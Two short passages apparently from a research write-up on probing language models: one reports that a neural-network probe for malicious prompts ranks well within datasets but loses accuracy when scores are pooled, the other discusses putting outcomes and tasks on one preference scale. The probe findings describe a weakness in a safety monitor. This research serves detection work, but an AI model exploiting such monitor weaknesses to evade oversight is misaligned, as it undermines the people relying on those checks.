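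David and colleagues found a similar problem with their probes for malicious prompts. When they left out one dataset at a time, a neural-network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the left-out datasets, but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores. The probe often ranked prompts correctly within a dataset, but its scores weren't comparable across datasets. Part of the drop may come from retraining the probe for each left-out dataset, which wouldn't happen with a single preference probe.

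Placing the library and the maths problem on one scale would require the model to choose between an outcome and a task. For example, it would have to say whether it would rather solve the problem or have the library open. The model could answer, but solving the problem is the only one of the two options that it can carry out itself.
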